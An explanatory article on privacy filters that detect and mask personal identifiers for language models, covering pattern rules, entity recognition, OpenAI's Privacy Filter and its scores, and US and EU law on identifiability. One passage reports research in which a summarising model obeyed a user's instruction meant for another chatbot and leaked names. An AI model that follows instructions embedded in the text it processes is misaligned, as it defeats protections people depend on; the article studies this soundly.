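# Identifier detection and privacy harm in language model data-protection filters

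## What privacy filters are for, and two texts that test them

A privacy filter is software that looks for personal details in a text and hides them before passing the text on. Companies that build or use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, run these filters because their products take in a lot of writing by and about real people. Some of it comes from web pages that developers collect for training. Users add more when they paste in complaints, CVs or medical letters and ask for a summary or a reply.

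A typical filter uses an identifier detector, a program that marks text of specified types, such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. The filter then acts on the marked text, usually by replacing it with a neutral label. Such filters existed before language models: in the 1990s, Latanya Sweeney's Scrub system removed identifiers from medical records using pattern templates and lists of known names, and later tools used machine learning (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, *Redacting Personal Data*, 2026).

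Organisations filter personal data mainly to limit what models learn about private individuals and how many copies of the data exist. OpenAI states on its *Consumer privacy* page that it wants its models to learn about the world, not about private individuals, so it tries to remove personal identifiers from its training sets. Yashwant and colleagues point out that when a company sends a customer's details to an outside model, those details also end up in the provider's systems, in application logs and in the traces that engineers keep for debugging. The company then has to protect every copy, and eventually delete it, under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

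In both cases, the identifier is a proxy for something harder to measure, the privacy of the person it belongs to. If it is a poor proxy, an organisation can hide the wrong details, losing useful text without protecting anyone.

### Where the filters sit

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Its expert report on language models, *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025), describes how a message to a hosted chatbot travels from the user through the provider's interface to the model, and how the answer comes back the same way. The provider may log both, and may later train on the log. Developers can put a filter at almost any point on this route, or earlier, when they assemble the training data.

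Privacy filters handle the most text when they are applied to training data. OpenAI first leaves out whole sources, such as sites that mainly gather personal information, according to its *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025). Finer filters edit the pages that remain. The developers of the open model Apertus used regular expressions, which are patterns that match text in a fixed format, to replace email addresses, IP addresses (the numbers of devices on the internet) and IBANs (international bank account numbers) with markers, according to *Apertus* (2025). The team behind ELMOD, a small German-first model for mobile devices, did much the same with email addresses, phone numbers, IBANs and credit card numbers, according to *From Data to Device* (2026). Neither list includes people's names. Scale is probably part of the reason, since the Apertus pipeline had to handle hundreds of terabytes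 and pattern matching takes little computation. Larger companies disclose less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions "advanced data filtering processes" that reduce personal information, but doesn't list the types they remove.

A filter can also work on the prompt, the text that a user or a program sends to the model. In the design that Yashwant and colleagues describe, a company's own software gathers the material and writes the prompt, and the filter then replaces each personal detail with a numbered label such as PERSON_1 before anything is sent outside the company. If the company needs the real values in the answer, its software can restore them using a record of what each label replaced.

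The protection a prompt filter gives depends a good deal on whose machine it runs on. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, define a trusted local environment as the user's device plus the systems of any intermediary the user trusts, such as a bank that offers its customers a chatbot. A filter inside that environment keeps details from the model's provider. If the filter runs on the provider's servers, the provider has already received the details, though the filter can still keep them out of storage.

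Many systems also add documents to the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches a collection, such as a company's files, and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. The model may then reveal personal information from the collection. One remedy is to run documents through a detector before they are stored, indexed or searched, which *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) lists among the uses of the freely available detector it documents. But editing the collection affects every later reader, including those entitled to the original, such as a doctor who needs the names when she searches her own patients' notes.

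Output filters check a model's text before the user sees it. They are the last chance to catch a personal detail, whether it came from the training data, the prompt or a retrieved file, and the EDPB report recommends them for that purpose. Many models' output also includes a chain of reasoning written before the answer, and *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) deals with personal details that leak there. According to the same paper, working systems often combine several kinds of detector at this stage: pattern-matching rules, models that recognise names of people and places, and classifiers trained on labelled examples.

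The last place to filter is the logs, which providers keep to find errors and improve their products. The EDPB report warns that logs accumulated over time can reveal patterns about a person that no single entry shows. OpenAI may train on what people type into ChatGPT, subject to their settings, so filtering stored conversations can also filter the next model's training data. If a company masks its prompts before sending them, the logs contain labels in place of the masked details.

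### The words for what a filter does

Yashwant and colleagues generated CVs of fictional people for their tests. One, for a warehouse worker named Andre Kowalczyk, contains an example of nearly everything a filter deals with.

An identifier is a piece of text that points to one person by itself, like Kowalczyk's email address. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) calls these "direct identifiers" and includes full names, home addresses and bank accounts among them. A guide to de-identifying government data from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023) adds that an identifier works within a particular context, which includes what other people already know. For example, a staff number identifies someone to the payroll office but not to a passer-by. Even a full name may belong to several people.

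A quasi-identifier is a detail that many people share but that can single out one person when combined with other details. Kowalczyk's date of birth, city (Memphis) and employer are all quasi-identifiers. Pilán and colleagues also mention nationality, places visited and number of criminal convictions, and they stress that the possible types are unlimited.

Personally identifiable information, or PII, is the term most engineers use and the least settled of these terms. NIST's glossary entry for PII lists several official US definitions. One covers information that can distinguish or trace a person's identity, alone or combined with other information. Another covers any information linkable to a person, including medical and employment records, so a diagnosis in a patient's file would count even if many other people share it. Garfinkel (2015) avoids the term in *De-Identification of Personal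 Information* because of such differences, since information can single out a person and still fall outside a given definition of PII.

In practice, PII is usually defined by a list. On the list that Yashwant and colleagues use, Kowalczyk's phone number, street address, ZIP code and date of birth are PII, while his city and employer are not. They keep the city because it is useful for the task and identifies nobody on its own. A ZIP code doesn't identify anybody on its own either, but their filter removes it. Such lists tend to include the obvious identifiers and a few quasi-identifiers, and some doubtful cases are decided by how useful the information is.

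A span is a continuous stretch of text that a detector marks or a human annotator labels. In Kowalczyk's CV, the name of a reference, "Greta Fontaine", is a span of fourteen characters. The detector reports the span's start, end and type.

The filter usually then masks the span, either removing it or replacing it with something uninformative, so "Greta Fontaine" becomes PERSON_2 or a row of asterisks. Numbered labels preserve the information that the reference and the job applicant are different people, but the model loses this information if every span becomes "REDACTED".

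Precision and recall are the two usual scores for a detector. Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct, and recall is the share of the items sought that the detector flagged. Suppose a CV contains nine personal details on the list and a detector marks eight spans. Six are correct, and the other two are a section heading and the word "jack" in "pallet jack", which it mistook for people's names. Its precision is six out of eight, or 75 percent, and its recall is six out of nine, or 67 percent. A filter with low recall leaks personal details, while one with low precision hides harmless words the model may need.

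Both scores cover only the types of information on the list. Researchers commonly ask people to mark those types in a set of documents, and then compare the detector's marks with theirs. If employers are not on the list, a detector can leave Kowalczyk's employer visible and still have perfect recall.

### Two messages

Two short texts, both invented, show how far the contents of such a list can lie from what matters to the person concerned.

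Text A goes to a courier: "Deliver to Nora Lindqvist, 8 Quay Street, phone 01632 960201."

Text B goes to an employer. Its sender reports that the only woman working as a harbour pilot on a small island, which the message names, had chemotherapy in March. (A harbour pilot guides ships in and out of port.)

Text A contains little besides identifiers. The courier needs Nora Lindqvist's name, address and phone number to deliver a parcel she is presumably expecting, and the message does her no harm. Text B gives a sex, an occupation, a place, a medical treatment and a month, but no name, number or street. It may still lead to someone losing her job.

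Most real messages contain both identifiers and circumstances, and the two are hard to separate. This pair of texts is useful because it separates them. It also brings in who receives the message, which a list of types leaves out. Ganesh and colleagues argue that makers of prompt filters have drifted towards one tool for every use and lost sight of such differences. These differences are central to contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from.

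People often use "privacy" to mean different things, and a filter that addresses one of them may not affect the others. Six questions distinguish these meanings. Each question applies to both Text A and Text B, and answering yes to one does not determine the answer to the next.

1. Is an identifier present? This is the only one of the six that an identifier detector addresses directly.
2. Does the law count the text as personal data? EU law uses that term for any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, so the answer may turn on more than the words on the page.
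3. Can someone find the person? Working out which real person a text without identifiers is about goes by the name of re-identification. It may take a search engine, or only a neighbour.
4. Can a reader deduce facts that the text does not state? This is attribute inference, and the reader may be a language model. The deduced fact could be an age, an income or an illness.
5. Could a model trained on the text repeat it? Memorisation means that a model retains particular training text in a form that someone can draw out of it, perhaps years later and for a reader whom the writer never had in mind.
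6. Is the flow improper, and does it harm anyone? An information flow is the passing of information about someone from a sender to a recipient under certain terms. A privacy harm is a setback to that person's interests from the collection, use, inference or disclosure of the information. The two halves of the question belong together, but a flow can break the rules of its setting and leave nobody worse off.

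## How identifier detectors work and what they miss

Some identifiers, like email addresses and card numbers, follow fixed formats, so a program can find them by matching the pattern. Names and street addresses vary much more, so a program has to rely partly on the surrounding words to identify them. Detectors use different methods for the two kinds, and those methods fail in different ways.

### Pattern rules and checksums

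A pattern rule for email addresses might match a run of letters, digits and dots, followed by an @ sign and a domain such as example.com. Rules like this are easy to check because anyone can read them to see why the program marked something.

Rules also do well on fixed formats. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports tests in which rules reached an F1 score of 100 percent on email addresses and 95.5 percent on bank card numbers. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high.

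Long numbers need a further check, because sixteen digits could be a card number or a parcel code. Many official numbers include a checksum, one or two digits that the issuer calculates from the rest. Payment cards use the Luhn algorithm. The program doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total must be divisible by 10. The standard test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30, so it passes. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail.

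About one in ten random strings of digits passes the Luhn check, so the check removes most accidental matches. IBANs have a stricter check. The program moves the first four characters to the end, turns letters into numbers (A becomes 10, B becomes 11 and so on) and divides the resulting number by 97. The remainder must be 1, which happens by chance about once in 97 tries.

Phone numbers and dates of birth have no checksum, so a rule for them will also mark order numbers and meeting dates in the same format. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) lists frequent false alarms and poor results on free text among the known weaknesses of regular expressions.

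A rule can also be too narrow. Singh and Narayanan (2025), in *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models*, tested three free detectors on 17,000 sentences built around identifiers from India, the UK, the US and other countries. They point out that card numbers can have from 12 to 19 digits, while detectors tend to look for four groups of four. The detectors also mislabeled Indian payment IDs, which look like abcd@okicici, as email addresses. This is harmless if the filter masks both types, but if a company masks payment details and keeps email addresses, the payment ID is left unmasked.

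### Finding names, and combining the methods

Most tools find names with named-entity recognition (NER). Developers train a model on texts in which people have marked the names of persons, organisations and places, so that it learns to predict those marks. The model uses the word itself, including its spelling and capitalisation, and the words around it. The surrounding words suggest that "Jordan" is a person in "Jordan called back" and a country in "flights to Jordan", a distinction that a list of names can't make.

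Microsoft Presidio, a widely used open-source tool, combines the two methods. Regular expressions and checksums handle identifiers such as card numbers, and an NER model from the spaCy library finds names and places. Each component returns a span, a type and a confidence score, and a nearby word such as "phone" can raise the score. *Introducing Rampart* (Groot and Coristine, 2026) describes a similar split in a filter that the US government's National Design Studio built to run in a web browser. Its regular expressions catch Social Security and other ID numbers, and a small language model catches names and street addresses. Some projects on clinical notes pool the results of several detectors.

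Hybrid tools still depend heavily on context. Singh and Narayanan wrote sentences that state the identifier's type ("Order was delivered to Zip Code 209011") and sentences that don't ("Order was delivered to 209011"). Presidio found no personal details in 3 percent of the simplest sentences that stated the type and 12 percent of those that didn't. For deliberately ambiguous sentences, the figures were 9 and 21 percent.

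Shortened identifiers are harder to detect. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Presidio found 23 percent of the details that appeared in full, but only 2 percent of partial ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a Social Security number. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose language model prompted to list personal details, found 84 percent of the partial ones. The test was hard for Presidio because it covered 51 types of detail and far more languages than the tool handles by default. Its misses still matter, because initials and partial account numbers are common in ordinary business records.

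### OpenAI Privacy Filter, step by step

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, is a single model that does the work of both the rules and the NER component, and it can run on a laptop. The model card by de Bourcy and colleagues gives enough detail to trace how it processes a text.

The filter has eight labels. Six cover the names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates of private persons. The other two cover account numbers and secrets such as passwords. The six are limited to private persons because OpenAI wants the filter to leave public information alone, so a president's name should stay.

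The filter first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then scores each token against 33 classes. One is "background", for everything that isn't personal. The other 32 are four versions of each of the eight labels, for a token that begins a span, lies inside it, ends it, or is the whole span. In Text A, if each word is one token, the filter should label "8 Quay Street" as begin-address, inside-address, end-address, and "Deliver" as background.

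The model processes the text once, in a single forward pass, and scores every token together. This is much faster than asking a chatbot to write the text out again without the names. OpenAI started with an ordinary language model, which writes one token at a time and uses only what came before. It then replaced the output layer and changed the model so that each token's scores also depend on the words that follow.

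Choosing the most probable class for each token separately can produce broken spans. In an invented example, a model processes the address "8 Quay Street". It assigns "8" a 90 percent probability of beginning an address and "Street" a 90 percent probability of ending one, but it assigns "Quay" a 50 percent probability of being background and a 40 percent probability of being inside an address. Separate choices would label "Quay" as background, leaving a gap between the beginning and end of the address. A filter that followed these labels might leave "Quay" visible.

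Privacy Filter avoids this with constrained Viterbi decoding, which picks the best labelling of the whole text and forbids impossible sequences, such as a begin-address followed by background. A permitted labelling's score is the sum of its token scores plus a score for each transition from one class to the next. For "8 Quay Street", the full-address labelling has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 0.32, before any transition scores, which is much higher than that of any other permitted labelling.

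Even ten tokens have 33 to the tenth power possible labellings, or about 1.5 quadrillion. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without listing them all. It moves through the text one token at a time and keeps, for each of the 33 classes, only the best labelling so far that ends in that class. At the last token, it picks the best of the 33 that remain.

The transition scores also let users trade precision against recall. Six settings adjust how readily the decoder starts a span, continues it, or stays in the background. If a hospital lowers the score for staying in the background, the filter will mark more text, catching more names but also more harmless words. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) balances precision and recall for several detectors by testing each one on 100,000 real chatbot conversations. For each type of detail, it uses the lowest threshold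 at which the detector wrongly reports that type in at most 0.1 percent of the conversations.

Text A resembles the model card's example, in which the filter marks a man's name, street address and phone number. The filter should therefore change Text A to "Deliver to [PRIVATE_PERSON], [PRIVATE_ADDRESS], phone [PRIVATE_PHONE]", and the courier can no longer deliver the parcel.

Very little in Text B fits any of the eight labels, none of which covers sex, occupation or medical treatment. The filter might treat the island as a location associated with a private person, or March as a date that identifies one, but de Bourcy and colleagues say that its training often preserves context that isn't strongly linked to a person. Masking both would hardly help, because the message would still be about the only female harbour pilot somewhere, and her employer would know who that is.

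### What the scores measure

Privacy Filter's best-known result is on PII-Masking-300k, a set of synthetic texts in six European languages with personal details labelled. After automatically removing some conflicting labels, de Bourcy and colleagues report a token-level precision of 0.940 and recall of 0.980, for an F1 of 0.960. They also report an F1 of 0.974 on a "corrected" version of the dataset.

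The same model produced both scores, and only the labels changed. The researchers had noticed that many of the filter's apparent false alarms were real personal details that the dataset didn't label. They had another model, GPT-5.4, review the spans that the filter had marked but the dataset had not. It judged that about 10,000 of these should have been labeled, and human reviewers agreed on all 100 that they checked. The researchers then excluded those spans from the score. Before the correction, 60 of every 1,000 flagged tokens counted as false alarms. Removing about 29 of them leaves 940 correct out of 971, a corrected precision of 0.968.

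The correction seems fair, but it could only raise the score. The review covered only spans that the filter had marked, so it could not find names that both the filter and the dataset's makers had overlooked. OpenAI's claim that the filter performs best on this benchmark relies on the corrected labels, which makes it difficult to compare the filter with tools that other developers tested on the original labels.

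Even a filter with a recall of 0.98 leaves personal details exposed in many documents. If a letter contains 20 such details and the filter has an independent 98 percent chance of catching each, it catches all 20 only about 67 percent of the time. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, therefore score whole documents. They developed bc2, a tool that uses a large language model to redact police reports for prosecutors in California. A report fails their test if even one name, mention of race or description of skin colour remains, and bc2 passed on 96.7 percent of narratives. It did better than leading open-source tools, including OpenAI's filter, although bc2's developers ran the comparison.

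Scores also depend on whose details count. SPY, a set of synthetic medical consultations and legal questions, labels only the details of the person asking the question. If a patient names her sister and the filter marks the name, that counts as an error. *GLiNER Guard* reports only recall on SPY for this reason. Privacy Filter's F1 on SPY rose from 0.545 to 0.962 after de Bourcy and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 10 percent of SPY's training texts. Before fine-tuning, its recall was 0.795 and its precision 0.414, so a good part of the improvement probably came from learning whose details SPY counts rather than from getting better at medical text.

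De Bourcy and colleagues also tested how much the filter relies on clues. They generated short English texts that contained a personal detail alone, a detail followed by a phrase stating what it was ("442 222 47571 is my home landline number"), or the same phrase placed first. Recall varied a great deal:

| Type of detail | No clue | Clue after | Clue before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 0.962 | 0.974 | 1.000 |
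| Person's name | 0.885 | 0.955 | 0.994 |
| Phone number | 0.318 | 0.574 | 0.919 |
| Date | 0.220 | 0.496 | 0.894 |
| Street or other address | 0.214 | 0.368 | 0.414 |

An email address is recognizable without a label, but an unlabeled phone number can look like any other string of digits, and the filter missed two thirds of them. Surprisingly, it also missed more than half of physical addresses even when they were labeled. These miss rates are hard to reconcile with the filter's recall of 0.98 on PII-Masking-300k, and they suggest that a company should test a detector on its own documents before relying on a published score.

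The clue can also be far from the identifier. In another test, a user says early in a conversation that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number, but gives the number only much later. Recall fell as the distance grew. De Bourcy and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few such cases, but the model's design also limits how far back a useful clue can be. In each of the model's eight layers, a token can draw on only the 128 tokens on either side, so information can travel at most 1,024 tokens (8 × 128). A definition further back than that cannot affect how the model labels the number.

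### Names and languages that detectors miss

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the filter on 32 datasets without fine-tuning it. On English customer-support messages, it scored an F1 of 0.975 for email addresses and 0.920 for phone numbers, but only 0.394 for names and 0.304 for addresses. Uppala counted a span as correct only if its boundaries matched exactly, which probably lowers the scores for names and addresses most. The overall F1 on these messages was 0.596 for the filter and 0.430 for Presidio.

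Privacy Filter is also weaker outside English. When the clue came first, de Bourcy and colleagues measured a recall of 0.956 in English and between 0.715 (Turkish) and 0.821 (Korean) in eleven other languages. Uppala found a far larger gap on a multilingual test of people's names, where the filter's F1 was 0.397 in English, 0.038 in Persian and 0.027 in Ukrainian. That test used encyclopaedic text, in which many names belong to public figures, and the filter is supposed to ignore those names. This may explain why even the English score is low, but not why it is more than ten times the Persian and Ukrainian scores.

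Naming customs matter within a language too. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) describes an audit of a working tool that removes identifiers from CVs before scoring them. The tool detected no part of names with a middle initial, such as "Ada K. Lovelace", because its rule for continuing a name didn't allow for an initial. After a repair, it removed 96.6 percent of surnames across 300 CVs, along with every email address and 87.9 percent of phone numbers. The auditors found the fault because they knew where every name was, but a company running such a tool on real applications usually lacks that information.

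Large language models might do better because they have seen so many names. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, using more than 12,000 real but uncommon names, each one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. The surname Adomite, for example, resembles the mineral adamite. They put the names into two-sentence texts that would make sense whether the name referred to a person or a thing, such as one about finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site. For comparison, they did the same with 200 popular American first names.

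All twelve language models did worse on the unusual names, and for most, recall fell by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. The best model, GPT-5-mini, had a recall of 0.996 on the popular names and 0.82 on the unusual ones, while GPT-4o's recall fell from 0.981 to 0.57. Names that resembled places caused little trouble, but those that resembled minerals were the hardest, and GPT-4o found only 10 percent of them.

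These texts were ambiguous by design, and people in Pham and colleagues' survey recognised only about two thirds of the unusual names as human. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer ones in the study generally had higher recall. The more lasting concern is how the errors are distributed across people. A filter that misses 2 percent of names at random protects everybody about equally, but one that misses the same names every time gives the people who have them very little protection. Pham and colleagues also cite earlier research that found demographic bias in older name detectors.

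Text in a conversation can also interfere with the filter. Pham and colleagues tested the prompts of Clio, a system that Anthropic uses to summarise conversations with its Claude models without revealing who took part. In their invented conversations, a user asked a chatbot for help rephrasing a text that contained an unusual name. On average, the name appeared in 3.9 percent of the summaries, rising to 18.2 percent when the user also asked the chatbot to keep it intact. The summarising model often followed that instruction, although the user had meant it for the chatbot.

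### Personal details in reasoning traces

*Safer Reasoning Traces*, from March 2026, measured how often personal details from a prompt reappear in a model's reasoning or its answer. The researchers planted one invented detail in each prompt, such as an email address or a credit card number, and asked the model for it. They ran this test 100 times on each of six models for each of eleven types of detail. The detail reappeared in 52.3 percent of runs with a plain question and in 86.3 percent when the prompt also told the model to reason step by step. On Llama 3.3, the rate for email addresses rose from 1 to 100 percent.

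These figures show that a model may write down a card number while reasoning even if it usually withholds the number when asked directly. That matters when a company stores the reasoning in its logs or shows it to someone other than the person who supplied the details. Every prompt asked directly for the planted detail, so the figures don't show how often models reveal personal details unprompted.

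The researchers then tried several detectors on the output. Simple pattern rules had a recall of 0.414, and Claude Opus, prompted to act as a judge, had 0.848. But Opus did badly on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning, where the pattern rules did better than every other method. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek-R1 reworks details as it reasons, so they no longer appear in forms the detectors recognize.

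### Masking too much

Detectors also hide text that identifies nobody. OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter includes a sample email about a product launch on September 18, 2026. The filter replaces the launch date with a label for private dates and a project file number with a label for account numbers. Anyone who received the masked email would have to ask when the launch was. Dates seem to be a general weakness. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports that dates made up 44.5 percent of the filter's false alarms on the 100 sample texts that OpenAI supplies with it.

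Common words cause similar errors. Walia and colleagues give the examples of "Will", which may be a witness's name or a verb, and "black", which may describe a person or a car. In a police report, the colour of a car may be evidence. Some newer filters try to keep the details that a task requires, but most detectors have no information about the task.

In the best-known case of excessive blocking, users found in late 2024 that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer" and broke off its answers with an error message. OpenAI soon lifted the block and told reporters that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. A few other names stayed blocked for longer, including those of people who had complained about false statements ChatGPT had made about them. Blocking a name may protect the person who complained, but it also prevents ChatGPT from discussing anyone else with that name.

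### Errors against a list

All the errors above are defined relative to a list of identifier types. Better training can reduce these errors, but it doesn't address whether the list contains the right types.

In California, before a prosecutor makes an initial decision on charges, the office must remove names, explicit mentions of race and descriptions of skin colour from the police report, so that race does not influence the decision. Walia and colleagues found that reports which met this standard still contained enough clues to help predict the arrested person's race, so a tool could remove everything on the state's list and still leave those clues in. When they also removed locations and other physical details, such as hairstyles, 43.1 percent of the remaining signal disappeared.

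De Bourcy and colleagues acknowledge that Privacy Filter finds only what its eight labels cover and is "not an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee." A detector that made no mistakes on those labels would remove nearly everything useful from Text A, but it could still let Text B reach the pilot's employer with her job and chemotherapy unredacted.

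## Personal data in law: lists of identifiers and the test of identifiability

Identifier detectors work from lists, and US health privacy law offers a list too. A hospital can treat a record as de-identified once it has removed 18 types of detail, provided it doesn't know that the rest would still identify the patient. EU law instead covers any information about a living person whom someone could realistically identify, whatever kind of detail makes that possible. A filter can therefore remove everything on its list and leave a text that is still personal data under EU law.

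### The list in US health law

The Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts how US health care providers, insurers and their contractors use and share identifiable patient information. The restrictions stop applying once an organisation has de-identified the information by either of the two methods the rule allows.

The first method is Safe Harbor. The organisation removes 18 types of identifier that belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, household members or employers. Most are obvious: names, phone and fax numbers, email, web and IP addresses, Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers, vehicle and device numbers, fingerprints and other biometrics, and full-face photographs. Two more types cover quasi-identifiers. The organisation must remove places smaller than a state, but it can keep the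 first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It can keep only the year of any date tied to the patient, such as a birth or an admission, and it must put all ages above 89 into a single group.

The eighteenth entry, "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code", is too broad to describe a specific type of identifier. *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (US Department of Health and Human Services, 2012) gives the example of a patient whose record lists the occupation "current President of State University". The guidance applies the list to free text as well as to database fields.

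Safe Harbor also requires that the organisation have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify the patient. This condition is fairly easy to meet, since the department doesn't count general awareness of re-identification research as actual knowledge. But a hospital that notices an identifying detail in a particular record can't ignore it just because it has removed everything on the list.

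The second method, Expert Determination, relies on a person with suitable statistical training instead of a list. The expert must find that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient is "very small", taking into account other information the recipient could reasonably get, and must document the analysis. No official number defines "very small". An expert may keep exact dates in a dataset that only a few researchers will see, or remove an unusual occupation that the first 17 entries of the first method's list don't cover.

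Privacy filters generally automate the first part of Safe Harbor, often with a shorter list of identifiers. They can't automate the actual-knowledge condition because it concerns what people in the organisation know. The catch-all entry is nearly as hard to automate, since any characteristic can be unique in the right setting.

Text A, the courier's message, and Text B, the message about the harbour pilot, would probably both fall outside HIPAA, which doesn't bind couriers or most employers. If a hospital had the same sentences in its files and applied Safe Harbor, a program that covered only the first 17 entries would remove the name, address and phone number from Text A and the island and month from Text B. That would leave a statement that the only woman working as a harbour pilot on some island had chemotherapy. A careful records officer would remove that description too, because being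 the only female pilot is a unique characteristic, much like being president of the university.

### The test in EU and Californian law

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Its examples of identifiers include names, identification numbers, location data, online identifiers and factors specific to someone's physical, genetic, economic, cultural or social identity. Recital 26, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, sets the test for whether a person is identifiable. The test considers all the means that the organisation responsible for the data, or anyone else, is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, given the cost, the time required and the available technology.

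The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which the board adopted as a draft in July 2026, divides this into two questions. One is whether the information relates to a person. It can do so through its content, as a medical record does, or through its purpose or effect. For example, a taxi company may collect its cars' locations to plan better routes, but the data also relate to the drivers because they reveal when each driver takes a break.

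The other question is whether someone can identify that person. For the EDPB, this means distinguishing them from others in a given context so that they can be treated differently, even without knowing their name. In the EDPB's example, a camera shows a street with many people in black suits and many people walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit walking a dog. That description identifies the person in that context.

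The California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy statute, uses a similar standard. Personal information includes anything that "could reasonably be linked, directly or indirectly, with a particular consumer or household". The long list that follows, from names to browsing history and inferences about a person's preferences, only illustrates this standard. The test for de-identified information also covers companies' conduct, since they must publicly promise not to re-identify the information and hold recipients to the same promise by contract.

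Both of the invented messages contain personal data under EU law. Text A identifies Nora Lindqvist by name, and Text B identifies the pilot to an employer who has only one woman in that job. Text B also contains health data, which the GDPR prohibits organisations from processing unless a specific exception applies. It therefore gets stronger legal protection than Text A, even though a detector would leave most of it unchanged.

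A real case closely resembled Text B. In 2020, the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, issued a press release about a scientist it accused of misusing a research grant. The release didn't name her, and an identifier detector would have found very little to mask in it, but it gave her gender and nationality, the size of the grant, and her father's connection to the university hosting the project, where he worked. In *OC v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that these details together could identify her, particularly to people in her field who knew her career. As the EDPB notes, the Court also took into account that OLAF had written the release for journalists, some of whom are better than the average reader at finding people.

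### The answer depends on who holds the data

If identifiability depends on the means available, the same text can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Court of Justice worked this out over about a decade, mostly in cases about codes and numbers.

In *Breyer* (2016), the German politician Patrick Breyer objected to government websites storing visitors' dynamic IP addresses, which internet providers assign temporarily. The website operators didn't know who was using an address, but the visitor's internet provider did. The Court held that the addresses were personal data for a website operator if it had legal means of getting the missing information. German law seemed to provide such means, since after a cyberattack the operator could go to the authorities, who could then obtain the name from the provider. The Court added that a means doesn't count if the law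 prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice.

*EDPS v SRB* (September 2025) is more relevant to language models because it concerned written comments. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing the commenters' identities with codes that only the SRB could trace. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

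The Court held that opinions relate to the people who express them, so the comments were personal data for the SRB. It also held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for every recipient. If the SRB's safeguards prevented Deloitte from identifying the commenters, the comments could be anonymous in Deloitte's hands. The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte as a recipient, because the duty to inform arises when an organisation collects the data, and at that point the SRB knew who the commenters were.

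A filter that turns names into PERSON_1 and PERSON_2 before a prompt leaves the company does roughly what the SRB did. The text is often still personal data for the model's provider, because of a rule that the EDPB draws from the purpose of the GDPR. When one organisation processes data on behalf of another, whether the data is personal is judged for both from the perspective of the organisation in charge. In one EDPB example, a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis. The records are personal data for the agency, even if it couldn't identify any customer, because it works on the retailer's instructions. In another, a hospital gives patient records without direct identifiers to an independent research institute. The institute decides for itself how to use the records, so whether they are personal data for it depends on its own ability to identify patients.

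Like the agency, providers of language models commonly work on their business customers' instructions. When they do, a masked prompt remains personal data for the provider, and the GDPR applies to it, as long as the customer can tell who PERSON_1 is. Masking is still worthwhile because it limits what a leak at the provider would expose, and the GDPR recommends pseudonymisation as a security measure.

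The EDPB adds that if an organisation can't identify anyone but is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who might, the data become personal for that organisation as well. The reform proposals described below targeted this part of the case law.

### The EDPB's procedure for testing anonymity

The rest of the anonymisation draft turns these principles into a procedure. The likelihood of identification must be insignificant but need not be zero. Depending on who could get hold of the data, organisations may need to consider rogue employees, friends, neighbours, journalists and cybercriminals. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would try to identify someone, because motives change and identification can happen by accident. Organisations can generally assume that people will obey a law against re-identification, unless there is enough evidence of a concrete risk that someone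 will break it. A contractual ban on re-identification can only supplement technical protection.

An organisation can apply the procedure in two ways. Under the contextual approach, it works out what each relevant party could do with the data. This follows the legal standard most closely, but the organisation can easily overlook something that one party knows. Under the simplified approach, it ignores differences between parties and asks whether anyone could identify the people in the data, assuming that any information needed to do so is available. This is easier and safer, but it can lead the organisation to treat anonymous data as personal. The EDPB says organisations may want to start with the simplified approach and switch to the contextual one if they find a problem.

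Either way, the organisation tests the data against three criteria:

| Criterion | The data meet it if | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | no unique combination of details relates to a single person | only one person in the data is both a woman and a harbour pilot |
| No linkage | nobody can connect a record with information about the same person elsewhere | sex, year of birth and part of a postcode match an entry in another dataset |
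| No inference | nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person | two salary totals reveal what one engineer earns |

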